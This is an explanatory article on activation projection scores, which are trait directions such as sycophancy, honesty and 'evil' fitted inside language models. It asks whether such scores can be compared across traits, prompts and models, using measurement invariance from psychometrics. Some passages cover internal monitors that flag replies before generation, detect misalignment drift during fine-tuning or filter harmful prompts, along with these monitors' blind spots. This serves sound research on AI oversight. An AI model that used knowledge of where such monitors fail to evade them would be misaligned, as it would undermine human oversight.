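# Can activation projection scores be compared across traits, prompts and models?

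## What is an activation projection score?

An activation projection score measures how far a language model's internal state lies along a chosen direction. Researchers fit the direction to a trait, such as honesty, extraversion or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and take a higher score to mean that the trait is more strongly present. The score is calculated from numbers the model computes while processing text, so it is available before the model starts its reply. Researchers use these scores to track a chatbot's character during a conversation or during training. They also compare scores across traits, prompts or models, and take the higher score to mean more of the trait. Whether these comparisons are valid depends on how the scores are computed.

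### Layers, tokens and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list it receives. The running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value for one token after one layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write this sum as the token's input embedding (the list it started with) plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block so far. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last word of a question can reflect the whole question. A 200-token reply in a 32-layer model produces 6,400 activations, so giving the reply a single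 score requires deciding which of them to use.

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Projection scores rest on the assumption that a trait corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in that space. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after the initial phase, traces the idea to Word2vec, an earlier system that represented words as vectors. In Word2vec, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". If the difference between male and female words corresponds to a direction, the difference between frank and flattering replies may too.

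### From example texts to a score

The most common method comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), who call the resulting directions "persona vectors". Given a trait's name and a short description, a strong language model writes questions likely to bring out the trait and two sorts of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), some calling for the trait and some for its absence. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used five pairs of prompts and forty questions for each trait, and kept half of the questions for testing. The model under study answers the questions under both sorts of prompt, and a judge model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The method then discards answers that score below a cut-off under prompts calling for the trait, or above it under prompts calling for its absence.

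What follows is arithmetic. For each remaining answer, take the activations at one layer and average them over the answer's tokens. Average again over all the answers that show the trait to get m⁺, and over all that do not to get m⁻. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, stop at the difference between the two, because they need it for steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations in order to change what the model does. For measurement there are two more steps:

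v = m⁺ − m⁻

d = v / ‖v‖

s = h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), d is the trait direction, h is a new activation from the same layer, and s is the projection score. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) project onto the difference without dividing by its length, so their scores also grow with the distance between the two groups of answers.

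Suppose a model has activations with three entries instead of thousands. Averaged over tokens, the activations for two sycophantic answers are (5, 1, 6) and (7, 3, 4), and those for two frank answers are (3, 0, 2) and (5, 2, 4). The group means are (6, 2, 5) and (4, 1, 3). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the trait direction is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). A new answer with the activation (6, 3, 3) has a score equal to its dot product with this direction, 4 + 1 + 2 = 7.

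The score of 7 is hard to interpret on its own. The sycophantic mean scores 8 on this direction and the frank mean scores 5, so the new answer is two-thirds of the way from frank to sycophantic. A score of zero only means that the activation is at right angles to the direction, so zero is not a natural floor, and in this example even the frank answers average 5. The dot product also discards most of the information in the activation, so an answer at (6, 9, 0) would also score 7, although the model is in a quite different state. Doubling every entry of an activation doubles its score. On Sun and Zhang's unscaled version, the new answer would score 21.

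A low score does not necessarily mean the opposite of the trait. Sun and Zhang fitted an altruism direction in Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play economic games, such as dividing $100 with a stranger. Prompts that urged altruism raised the scores, but prompts that urged selfishness left them about the same as with no prompt. The model may be self-interested by default, or the direction may track altruism and have little to do with selfishness. In that case, low scores have no clear meaning.

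### Difference of means and regression

Subtracting one group mean from another uses only the centres of the two groups. The main alternative is regression, which uses the individual examples and can work with grades of a trait. Give each example i a trait grade tᵢ and an activation aᵢ, and fit

tᵢ = w · aᵢ + b + error

so that the squared errors add up to as little as possible. The weight vector w then serves as the trait direction. Least squares does not give w a length of one. Left as it is, and with the constant b added back, the projection is a predicted grade in the units of the original grading. Scaling w to length one gives those units up. Where the labels are only yes or no, researchers often use logistic regression instead, which, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, picks the direction that best sorts the training activations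 into their classes.

The methods give different directions when examples within a group vary a lot. Suppose the toy model has the same two means, but a larger sample shows that the first entry varies within each group with a variance of 4, perhaps because it also tracks the length of the answer, while the other two entries vary independently with a variance of 1. A direction meant to separate the groups should then give less weight to the first entry. The standard correction, Fisher's discriminant, divides each entry of (2, 1, 2) by its variance, which gives (0.5, 1, 2), or about (0.22, 0.44, 0.87) when scaled to length one. On this direction the frank mean scores 3.9, the sycophantic mean 6.5 and the new answer 5.2, so the same answer now lies halfway between the groups.

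Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters in three models from different families, using directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment that ranged from the plain mean difference to a variance-corrected version. Near the corrected end, a randomly chosen example with the property outscored one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference and 50% by chance. Directions nearer the mean difference were better for steering. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as far as the mean difference did, with the side effect on unrelated text held equal. For sentiment, it steered about as well. The figures may not carry over to regression on graded scores, because these directions were computed by formula from yes-or-no labels. The reason the best directions for detection and steering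 can differ is general, though: a direction can separate examples well by giving less weight to noisy entries that the model still uses.

The choice of method sometimes makes little difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares mean-difference and logistic-regression directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For compassion, the cosine was 0.98 in one of the models tested and 0.99 in the other. For honesty, it was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

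### The Big Five in Llama 3.3 70B

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) is the fullest test of regression on graded traits. Frising and Balcells wanted directions for the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists most often measure: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. To get activations with known trait scores, they had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a standard 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Elizabeth Bennet and Tony Soprano. For each item, such as "I feel little concern for others", the model rated its agreement and gave a short explanation in character. The ratings added up to five trait scores per character, all within the range of scores from 300,000 human respondents. Frising and Balcells used the explanations, with names removed, as the character's description.

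Next they put each description into the system prompt and asked ten everyday questions. These ranged from questions whose answers could reveal personality ("Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision") to questions whose answers could reveal almost none ("What are the three primary colors?"). They recorded activations at every layer in three ways: at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the prompt, and averaged over the reply. Before fitting, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, which made the regression more stable.

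The same model supplied the scores, descriptions and activations in this design, so the directions capture that model's representation of traits such as agreeableness. Ten items on a five-point scale allow only 41 different totals, far fewer than the thousands of weights in w, so a perfect fit to the training data would prove nothing. The descriptions may also convey more than the five traits. When Frising and Balcells showed ChatGPT-5 the Soprano description, its first guess was Tony Soprano, with 95% confidence.

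The main evidence is therefore the test with new material. The researchers prompted the model to answer in keeping with single adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait, then projected the activation at the last prompt token onto the directions fitted at that position. The projections cleanly separated high-end from low-end adjectives for all five traits, best in the middle to late layers. Directions for different traits also overlapped little. An unsupervised method found the directions along which the activations varied most, and these were almost at right angles to the trait directions fitted at the last token.

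Steering worked less well. The model had to choose the five statements that fitted best from ten about extraversion, five on each side. Adding an extraversion direction fitted to activations averaged over the prompt shifted the choices steadily from one side to the other. The direction fitted at the last token, the position used in the adjective test, never fully reversed the choices, which levelled off at around 60 to 40. When the system prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. The researchers saw little change in open-ended answers, but they judged this by reading the outputs and acknowledge that personality may be hard to see in a reply to an unhappy customer.

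A direction can still be useful for measurement when steering along it has little effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes cases in which a concept is present in the activations but steering along its direction does nothing, because the direction barely connects to the model's output. The adjective test supports using a direction for detection, since activations from "high" prompts lie further along it than those from "low" prompts. The test does not show whether equal steps along the direction correspond to equal amounts of the trait.

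### Choices that change the number

Anyone who builds a score for a trait such as sycophancy has to make several choices that the trait's name doesn't determine, including which layer to use. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tracks persona directions through the layers of two models and finds that they change gradually, then turn sharply at a single layer, which is layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. A direction from before the turn is therefore a poor substitute for one from after it. Lambert says the usual practice is to keep the layer where steering has the strongest effect. But the best direction for steering can differ from the best one for detection, so the best layer may well differ too.

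The choice of token matters as much. The persona-vector recipe averages activations over the whole reply, whereas Nghiem and colleagues take only the final token of the input, before the reply begins. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) fits Big Five directions to 200 pairs of matched sentences, using the last token of each sentence. The position is also easy to get wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), a study of whether models detect that they are being tested, reports that fixed positions often caught padding or end-of-text tokens. It instead set the position separately for each model, at the closing bracket of a multiple-choice answer. Even a correct position can differ between fitting and use. The kind of monitor Lambert describes takes a direction fitted on averages over replies and applies it to the last token of a prompt.

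Extraction prompts can change the direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) fitted three "evil" directions in the open model OLMo-3-7B, one each from descriptions of a malicious character, dialogues and stories. Each pair of directions had a cosine below 0.5, which means they were more than 60 degrees apart. Steering with any of the three made the model's text more evil, but in different ways. The dialogue direction, for example, produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism. Two laboratories could therefore give the same reply different "evil scores", even if both used directions that work for steering.

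The choice of judge used to filter the examples mattered less. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and kept everything else fixed, the directions obtained with the two judges had a cosine of at least 0.93 for each of four traits. The share of example pairs that passed the judge varied with their source. In the "evil" comparison, 72% of pairs from character descriptions passed, compared with 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues. Zeng and colleagues could not fit an "evil" direction in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because the model refused to write the examples, so they used a direction from a fine-tuned variant.

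### What people use the scores for

Lambert writes that projecting the activation at the last prompt token predicts how strongly the reply will show a trait, so a monitor can flag the reply before it starts. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes a similar live measure of how far a model has drifted from its default assistant character during a conversation. Auditors also use trait directions to map what a model does by default and what it resists. Zeng and colleagues did this for 53 traits in two models, but they used the directions to steer the models and based their conclusions on a judge's ratings of ordinary and steered text.

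Comparing checkpoints, the saved states of a model in the course of training, is the use closest to measurement proper. Nghiem and colleagues fit seven directions, among them honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, in the original model. They run 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run, project the average activation, and subtract the original model's score:

Δs = s(checkpoint) − s(original)

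A statistical model, calibrated separately for each language model, uses the seven changes to predict how often the checkpoint gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. On three fine-tuning datasets not used to develop it, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that all such methods need access to the model's internals. Outsiders therefore cannot use them to study a closed model.

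That result shows that projection scores can carry information about behaviour, but it comes from changes within one model, read against that model's own calibration data. People often compare scores across traits, prompts and models as well. If a reply scores 7 on sycophancy and 4 on honesty, someone may conclude that it is more sycophantic than honest, although each score is measured along its own direction from its own starting point. If the same model scores 7 on sycophancy in medical conversations and 5 in coding sessions, the gap may come from more flattery or from the medical subject matter. Different models have separate activation spaces and need separately fitted directions. In the four models that Nghiem and colleagues used for their main experiments, typical activations differed in length by a factor of about 80, so a raw score of 7 could be large in one model and negligible in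 another.

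## What must hold before two scores can be compared?

Survey researchers face the same problem with questionnaires as model researchers do when a higher score could reflect either more flattery or medical subject matter. When people in one country score higher on social trust than people in another, they may be more trusting, or the translated questions may be easier to agree with. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, measurement invariance is the condition under which only a difference in the trait, or chance, can explain such a gap.

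### The measurement model

The standard definition comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, originally a presidential address to the Psychometric Society. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. ξ (xi) is the latent trait, the unobserved quantity behind the score, and y is a particular amount of it. In other words, among cases with the same amount of the trait, scores have the same distribution in every group. Groups may still differ in how much of the trait they have. *Don't let MI be misunderstood*, a preprint, treats invariance as the causal claim that group membership may change a score only by changing the trait.

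To find out where invariance fails, psychometricians need a model of how the trait produces the score. The usual one is a straight line:

score = intercept + loading × latent trait + error

s = α + λξ + ε

The intercept α is the expected score when the latent trait is at zero. The loading λ is the number of points the score gains with each extra unit of the trait, and the error ε covers everything else that changes the score from case to case. Sühr and colleagues note that the straight line is a simplification. For projections, it also goes beyond what Frising and Balcells' adjective test examined, since that test compared only the high and low ends of each trait.

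In an example with two groups and no error term, group A has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 2, while group B has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1. A case from group A has 2 units of the trait, and a case from group B has 1.5 units.

A: 0 + 2 × 2 = 4

B: 3 + 1 × 1.5 = 4.5

The case from group B ranks higher although it has less of the trait. Group A might be ordinary chat and group B medical conversation, where the subject matter alone shifts activations three units along the sycophancy direction, even when the model isn't being sycophantic. The arithmetic is correct, and a reader can't tell from the two scores that the ranking is wrong.

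### Configural, metric, scalar and strict invariance

Psychometricians look for such differences by measuring the same trait with several indicators, such as questions in a questionnaire, and comparing how the indicators behave in each group. They distinguish levels of invariance by how much of the measurement model is the same across groups.

Configural invariance requires only that the same indicators measure the same trait in every group. A researcher can then compare patterns, for example by saying that the questions about sociability belong together in two countries. Scores cannot be compared at this level, according to *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review of the field by Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023). If even configural invariance fails, the same questions may measure different traits in different groups, or the same trait may show up in different questions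 (Cintron, Matthay and McCoach, 2023, *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*).

With metric invariance the loadings are equal too, so a unit of the trait is worth the same number of points in every group, and differences between scores can be compared across groups. If A and B both had a loading of 2, a four-point gap between two cases would mean two units of the trait in either group. With B's actual loading of 1, the same gap in B would mean four units. Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States. With metric invariance, a researcher can compare how steeply attitudes change with age in the two countries, but cannot say which country is more favourable on average.

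That last comparison is of levels, so it requires scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts to the earlier conditions. Cases with the same trait level then have the same expected score in every group. Cintron and colleagues point out that anyone who compares average or total scores across groups already assumes scalar invariance. Anyone who compares a model's average projection in medical conversations with its average in coding sessions makes the same assumption.

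Strict invariance also requires the errors to have the same variance. Meredith argued that fairness in admissions and employment testing depends on it, and Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing constructs. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies leave it out because it doesn't directly affect comparisons of means.

Unequal error variance does affect alarms. A monitor might flag any reply scoring above 6 in two contexts where the trait, intercept and loading are equal and replies average 4. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in one context and 2 in the other, the monitor will flag about 2% of replies in the first and 16% in the second. Turning scores into yes-or-no answers also makes latent means harder to compare. *Does strict invariance matter* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) found that scalar invariance is enough for comparing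 latent means when items have several ordered answers, but not when they have only two.

Even under strict invariance, two replies from different groups can have the same score but different trait estimates. Suppose the intercept is 0, the loading is 1, and the trait and error variances are both 1 in each group, but the average trait is 0 in one group and 4 in the other. If a reply from each group scores 2, the best estimate of its trait is halfway between that score and its group's average, so it is 1 in the low group and 3 in the high one. Averaging over many replies shrinks the error and removes most of this discrepancy, which is one reason to be more careful with a single reply than with a mean over a hundred.

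### Differential item functioning

One bad question can make a test fail. Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an indicator gives different scores to cases that have the same level of the latent trait but come from different groups. If only the intercept differs between groups, the gap in scores is constant and the DIF is uniform. If the loading differs, the gap changes with the trait and the DIF is non-uniform. The table compares group A from the earlier example with two other groups, the last being group B.

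| Latent trait | Group A: intercept 0, loading 2 | Intercept 3, loading 2 (uniform DIF) | Group B: intercept 3, loading 1 (non-uniform DIF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 8 |

With uniform DIF, subtracting 3 from every score in the affected group corrects them. No constant can correct group B's scores, because they are two points too high when the trait is weak and two points too low when it is strong, with no gap at a trait of 3. A researcher who checked only cases near 3 would conclude that the indicator worked the same way in both groups.

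Long-established questionnaires have DIF too. Cintron and colleagues examined eight questions about depression, such as how often someone felt down or hopeless, in a survey of 30,215 American adults. They split the sample into 16 groups by age, gender, race and education. About 5% of the intercepts and 24% of the loadings differed in one or more groups. They judged these differences mild enough to compare the groups' averages.

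### Cases, indicators and groups in a language model

In a survey, the cases are people, the indicators are questions and the groups are often countries. For activation scores, the cases can be responses, personas that researchers have told the model to adopt, or checkpoints from a training run. The indicators can be separate test prompts, each with its own projection score, or several independently fitted trait directions. The groups can be contexts, such as medical and coding conversations, or different models. For example, Frising and Balcells' 406 fictional characters could serve as cases and their ten everyday questions as indicators, with a second model as a second group.

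The choice of cases affects whether researchers can estimate loadings. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on whether a model is an individual or a population. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a handful of originals, so they are not 4,500 independent cases. When Sühr and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a population and gave it the same 60-question personality test 100 times, its answers to 18 questions never varied, and the researchers had to drop those questions. A loading measures how much a score changes with the trait, so researchers cannot estimate it from cases that all have the same amount of the trait. Personas ranging from frank to fawning would help more than repeated runs of one prompt.

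The standard model assumes that the errors of different indicators are unrelated. This assumption can fail when the indicators are projections of one activation onto several directions, because the projections share that activation's noise. If the noise is equally large in every direction of activation space, the correlation between the errors of two projections equals the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 0.5 for directions 60 degrees apart. An analysis that ignores this correlation will count shared noise as part of the trait. Separate prompts carry less of this risk because each produces its own activation.

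Several directions may also fail at the configural level. For example, the three "evil" directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted in one model may measure three different traits. Between models, even the starting assumption lacks support in some areas. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, in a review of work on cultural values, that researchers have found value directions inside individual models but have not established that different models use the same ones.

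### The single-indicator problem

Most published comparisons use one direction and one average over prompts. This gives only one indicator, which is not enough to separate the intercept and loading from the trait. Group B's score of 4.5 came from an intercept of 3, a loading of 1 and a trait of 1.5, but an intercept of 0, a loading of 3 and a trait of 1.5 would also give 4.5. So would group A's intercept of 0 and loading of 2 with a trait of 2.25, and B would then have more of the trait than A. Scaling the trait direction to length one does not solve this, because it sets the units of distance in activation space but not how far an activation moves when the trait rises by one unit.

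Scoring more replies with the same indicator does not help either. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one indicator still gives only two summary numbers for each group, a mean and a variance. The model has five unknowns for each group: the intercept, the loading, the error variance, and the mean and variance of the trait. With two groups, the researcher may choose the trait's zero point and unit freely in one of them, which leaves eight unknowns to estimate from four numbers.

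Three indicators change the position, because they also have covariances, which measure how far two scores rise and fall together. Suppose three test prompts go to a set of personas in ordinary chat, and call the covariance between prompts 1 and 2 c₁₂, and so on. If the trait has a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, then

c₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, c₁₃ = λ₁λ₃, c₂₃ = λ₂λ₃

λ₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

With covariances of 2, 1 and 2 in chat, the loadings are 1, 2 and 1. If the same prompts and personas give covariances of 1, 1 and 1 in medical conversations, the loadings there are all 1. Prompt 2 then responds to the trait twice as strongly as the others in chat but no more strongly than the others in medicine, so it has non-uniform DIF. Over two groups, three indicators supply 18 means, variances and covariances, while a model with equal loadings and intercepts has 14 unknowns. The four surplus quantities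 make it possible to test the assumption of invariance, which a single indicator does not allow.

Even then, a bias stays hidden if it raises every indicator in proportion to its loading, because the result is identical to a real rise in the trait. A system prompt could bias every test prompt in this way at once by shifting all of the model's activations. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, used the European Social Survey to examine whether an invariance test would detect the effect of a change in survey method. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire alone, while the others kept their interviewers. People probably report less trust when no interviewer is there to impress, so scores from the two sets of countries were not comparable. Bratt concluded that passing an invariance test does not guarantee that measures are equivalent.

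GYROval, a benchmark of cultural values, may have the same kind of bias. It gives models scenarios with two options and counts how often they pick, for example, the more secular one. Didenko and colleagues could identify the counted option automatically in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore gain points on nearly every item, which would act like a model-specific intercept. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its details no longer exist. The twenty models ranked similarly across topics and roles, and the eleven also tested in Russian and at a second sampling temperature ranked similarly across those conditions. Rankings held even where scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but a constant bias in each model would also produce stable rankings.

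### Two traits have no shared scale

Everything so far concerns one trait in two groups. A reply that scores 7 on sycophancy and 4 on honesty raises a different difficulty:

7 = α₁ + λ₁ξ₁ + ε₁

4 = α₂ + λ₂ξ₂ + ε₂

The latent traits ξ₁ and ξ₂ are different quantities. Measurement invariance concerns whether cases with the same amount of a trait score alike, but an amount of sycophancy cannot be equal to an amount of honesty. Even if both lines had identical intercepts and loadings, the model would not define what it means for the reply to be "more sycophantic than honest". Didenko and colleagues make this point about the main frameworks for human values. A position on self-direction in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme does not convert into a position between sacred and secular values in Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's scheme.

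We can compare a woman's height and weight by rank, for example by saying that she is taller than 90% of women and heavier than 60% of them. Without a rule such as using ranks, we can't say whether she is taller than she is heavy. The result also depends on the population, since her ranks would be different among basketball players. Placing scores from different measures on a common scale by a stated rule is called linking. Ranking traits against each other always involves linking, and no test of invariance can determine which rule to use.

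### Is invariance necessary?

Much of psychometrics treats invariance as a precondition for comparing groups. Leitgöb and colleagues argue that without it, groups that differ on a trait can get the same score, and groups that are equal on it can get different scores. Sühr and colleagues apply the same standard to psychological tests given to language models. They argue that if a test is not invariant between people and models, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two, and in both cases a model's score does not mean the same thing as a person's.

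Their example is the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which measures open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 among 470 people, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in their answers. Over the hundred runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait accounted for about 6%. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a failure at the configural level. Answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did not sort into the five traits that the test separates in people. The models also tended to agree with opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". On a five-point scale, this bias averaged close to zero among a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models.

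Those models are old, but later evidence is consistent with the earlier results. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Meyer and others that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Scores on statements worded for a trait and scores on statements worded against it correlated negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively in the models (0.61 to 0.81).

This matters for trait directions whenever the grades come from a questionnaire, as they did for Frising and Balcells. Their characters' scores all fell within the human range, but Sühr and colleagues explain why such a match is weak evidence. Personality tests mix statements for and against each trait, so a model that gives every statement the same answer can get an ordinary total. The adjective test separately supports Frising and Balcells' directions, but Sühr and colleagues' argument weakens the case for going further and treating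 a projection as a predicted human personality score.

The main opposition to invariance tests comes from researchers who compare values across countries. One of them is Christian Welzel, whose index of "emancipative values" is not invariant across countries, according to an analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) objected that a measure can fail the usual tests even if it is strongly linked to the things it should predict, because the tests assess internal coherence, meaning whether the items in a scale go together in the same way everywhere.

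Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argued in *Non-Invariance* that loadings can differ between countries even if everyone understands the questions in the same way, because questionnaire scales have a top and a bottom. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers that average 5 can have a variance of up to 25, but answers that average 9 can have a variance of at most 9. A country near the top has less room for its answers to vary together, which can change its loadings. Non-invariance therefore does not prove that people understand the questions differently. They also found that non-invariance did not affect how strongly their index was linked to other variables.

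Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that statistical models for ordered answers can handle scales with fixed ends. They also objected that links to other variables cannot replace a test of invariance, because using them to validate a measure across groups already assumes that the measure is comparable. In their two examples, violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, restated their own argument about such scales as a mathematical proof and maintained that the standard signs of non-invariance are inconclusive when group averages lie far apart.

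The arithmetic argument is weak for activation projections. A projection has no fixed maximum or minimum, so a ceiling is unlikely to be the reason if loadings differ between two contexts. The argument applies better to a judge model's ratings from 0 to 100.

The objection about external links applies in full. In the example of groups A and B, the score tracks the trait perfectly within each group, so it would predict any consequence of the trait equally well in both, but it would still rank the groups wrongly. External evidence can support a comparison between groups only if one formula, with the same constants, predicts the outcome in both. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their predictor of harmful answers separately for each language model, so its accuracy is not evidence that a given score means the same thing in two models.

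Welzel and his co-authors also defend their index as formative, which means that the items make up the quantity instead of reflecting a hidden cause. Bratt's example of a formative measure is alcohol consumption. A researcher can add up units of beer and wine without expecting beer drinkers to drink wine, and there is no latent trait for the items to measure unequally. Meuleman and colleagues reply that the case for treating values this way is too weak. Someone could define a sycophancy index as the average projection over fifty named prompts and compare two models on it without further assumptions, but the result would apply only to those prompts. Anyone who concludes from it that one model is more sycophantic than the other is again assuming a latent trait behind the score.

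The statisticians Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whose 2023 paper Bratt discusses, reject the requirement for a different reason. They argue that once invariance fails, the difference between two groups depends on a decision that can't be made from the data alone. Suppose three test prompts, all with a loading of 1, average 0, 0 and 0 in one context and 1, 1 and 4 in another. If all three prompts count equally, the trait is 2 units higher in the second context. If a researcher drops the third prompt as faulty, the trait is 1 unit higher. Dropping the prompt may remove a distortion or a part of the trait that really does differ between the contexts, and deciding which takes knowledge of the subject. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still want researchers to show that their measures are equivalent, but by arguments about content, with statistical tests as a screening tool.

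How much non-invariance matters varies between datasets. Bratt analysed answers about social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries, with three questions for each kind of trust. Scalar invariance did not hold, yet simple country averages correlated at 0.983 to 0.999 with scores from a method that adjusts for unequal loadings and intercepts. The simple averages made the results look more certain than they were, and Bratt warns that a correlation of 0.98 can hide a large error for one or two countries. Both sets of scores also came from the same questions, so a bias common to all three questions would affect both. Averaging over thousands of people reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

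Even a single question correlated at about 0.96 or more with the adjusted scores in Bratt's data, so one indicator can evidently be enough. But Bratt could check this only because the survey included the other two questions. A study that reports one projection for each model has nothing to check it against.

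## What does each way of rescaling correct?

Researchers who have only one projection for each trait or model cannot estimate its intercept and loading, so they often rescale the scores to make them comparable. Most rescalings subtract one number, c, and divide by another, k. In the measurement model, s = α + λξ + ε, this gives

(s − c)/k = (α − c)/k + (λ/k)ξ + ε/k

The new intercept is (α − c)/k and the new loading is λ/k. Comparing levels of a trait between two groups requires c and k to give both groups the same new intercept and the same new loading. The ideal choice in each group is c = α and k = λ, which leaves the trait plus some error. Each method replaces α and λ with something easier to compute, such as the length of a vector or the average score on ordinary texts.

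### Scaling the direction to length one

The standard projection score already includes one rescaling, because its formula divides by the length of the fitted vector:

s = h · v / ‖v‖

Here c is zero and k is ‖v‖, so the intercept, loading and error are all divided by ‖v‖. This rescaling is useful for directions from regression, because their length depends on the units of the grades. Grading a trait from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 makes the weight vector 100 times longer without changing its direction.

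Scaling v to length one reduces the gap between a trait's two mean scores from ‖v‖² to ‖v‖. In the earlier three-entry example, the gap between the sycophantic and frank means falls from 9 to 3. Loadings can still differ across traits, because if the example texts for honesty lie twice as far apart as those for sycophancy, honesty has twice the gap after scaling.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool that shows people a chatbot's likely personality before they talk to it. The tool projects the activation at the last token of the user's system prompt onto eight trait directions in Llama-3.2-3B and displays the results in one chart. After dividing by vector length, the traits were still on substantially different scales, so the researchers added a further rescaling based on extreme prompts.

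The length of a vector can also carry information. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, fitted vectors for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that pleasant emotions tended to have longer vectors (correlation 0.41). The shortest vectors were for diffuse negative states such as "troubled" and "upset", although "hysterical" had one of the longest. Hollowell interprets length as the scale of the representation rather than the intensity of the emotion. If that is right, dividing by length loses little information, and unscaled scores would tend to be larger for pleasant emotions regardless of the text.

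### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the activation:

cos(h, v) = h · v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖) = s / ‖h‖

Cosine similarity divides each activation's projection by that activation's own length. If some activations are longer because every entry is multiplied by the same factor, for reasons unrelated to the trait, this division removes the difference.

Activations also differ in other ways, which can make cosine similarity change the ranking. In the three-entry example, the new answer, (6, 3, 3), was two-thirds of the way from the frank mean to the sycophantic one. Its cosine is 0.953, compared with 0.981 for the frank mean and 0.992 for the sycophantic mean. The answer looks less sycophantic than the average frank one because cosine similarity depends only on the proportions of the entries, and those of (6, 3, 3) are further from the trait direction's 2 : 1 : 2 than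 the frank mean's are. Cosine similarity also does not remove an offset that medical subject matter adds along the direction, because it subtracts nothing.

It can still help with detection. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built a filter for harmful prompts that projects a prompt's last token onto a separate harm direction at every layer. A small classifier then uses seven figures that summarize these projections, such as the final value and how steadily the values rise with depth. They measured accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the filter misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones.

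| Scaled to length one | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vector | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Direction only | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Direction and activation | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

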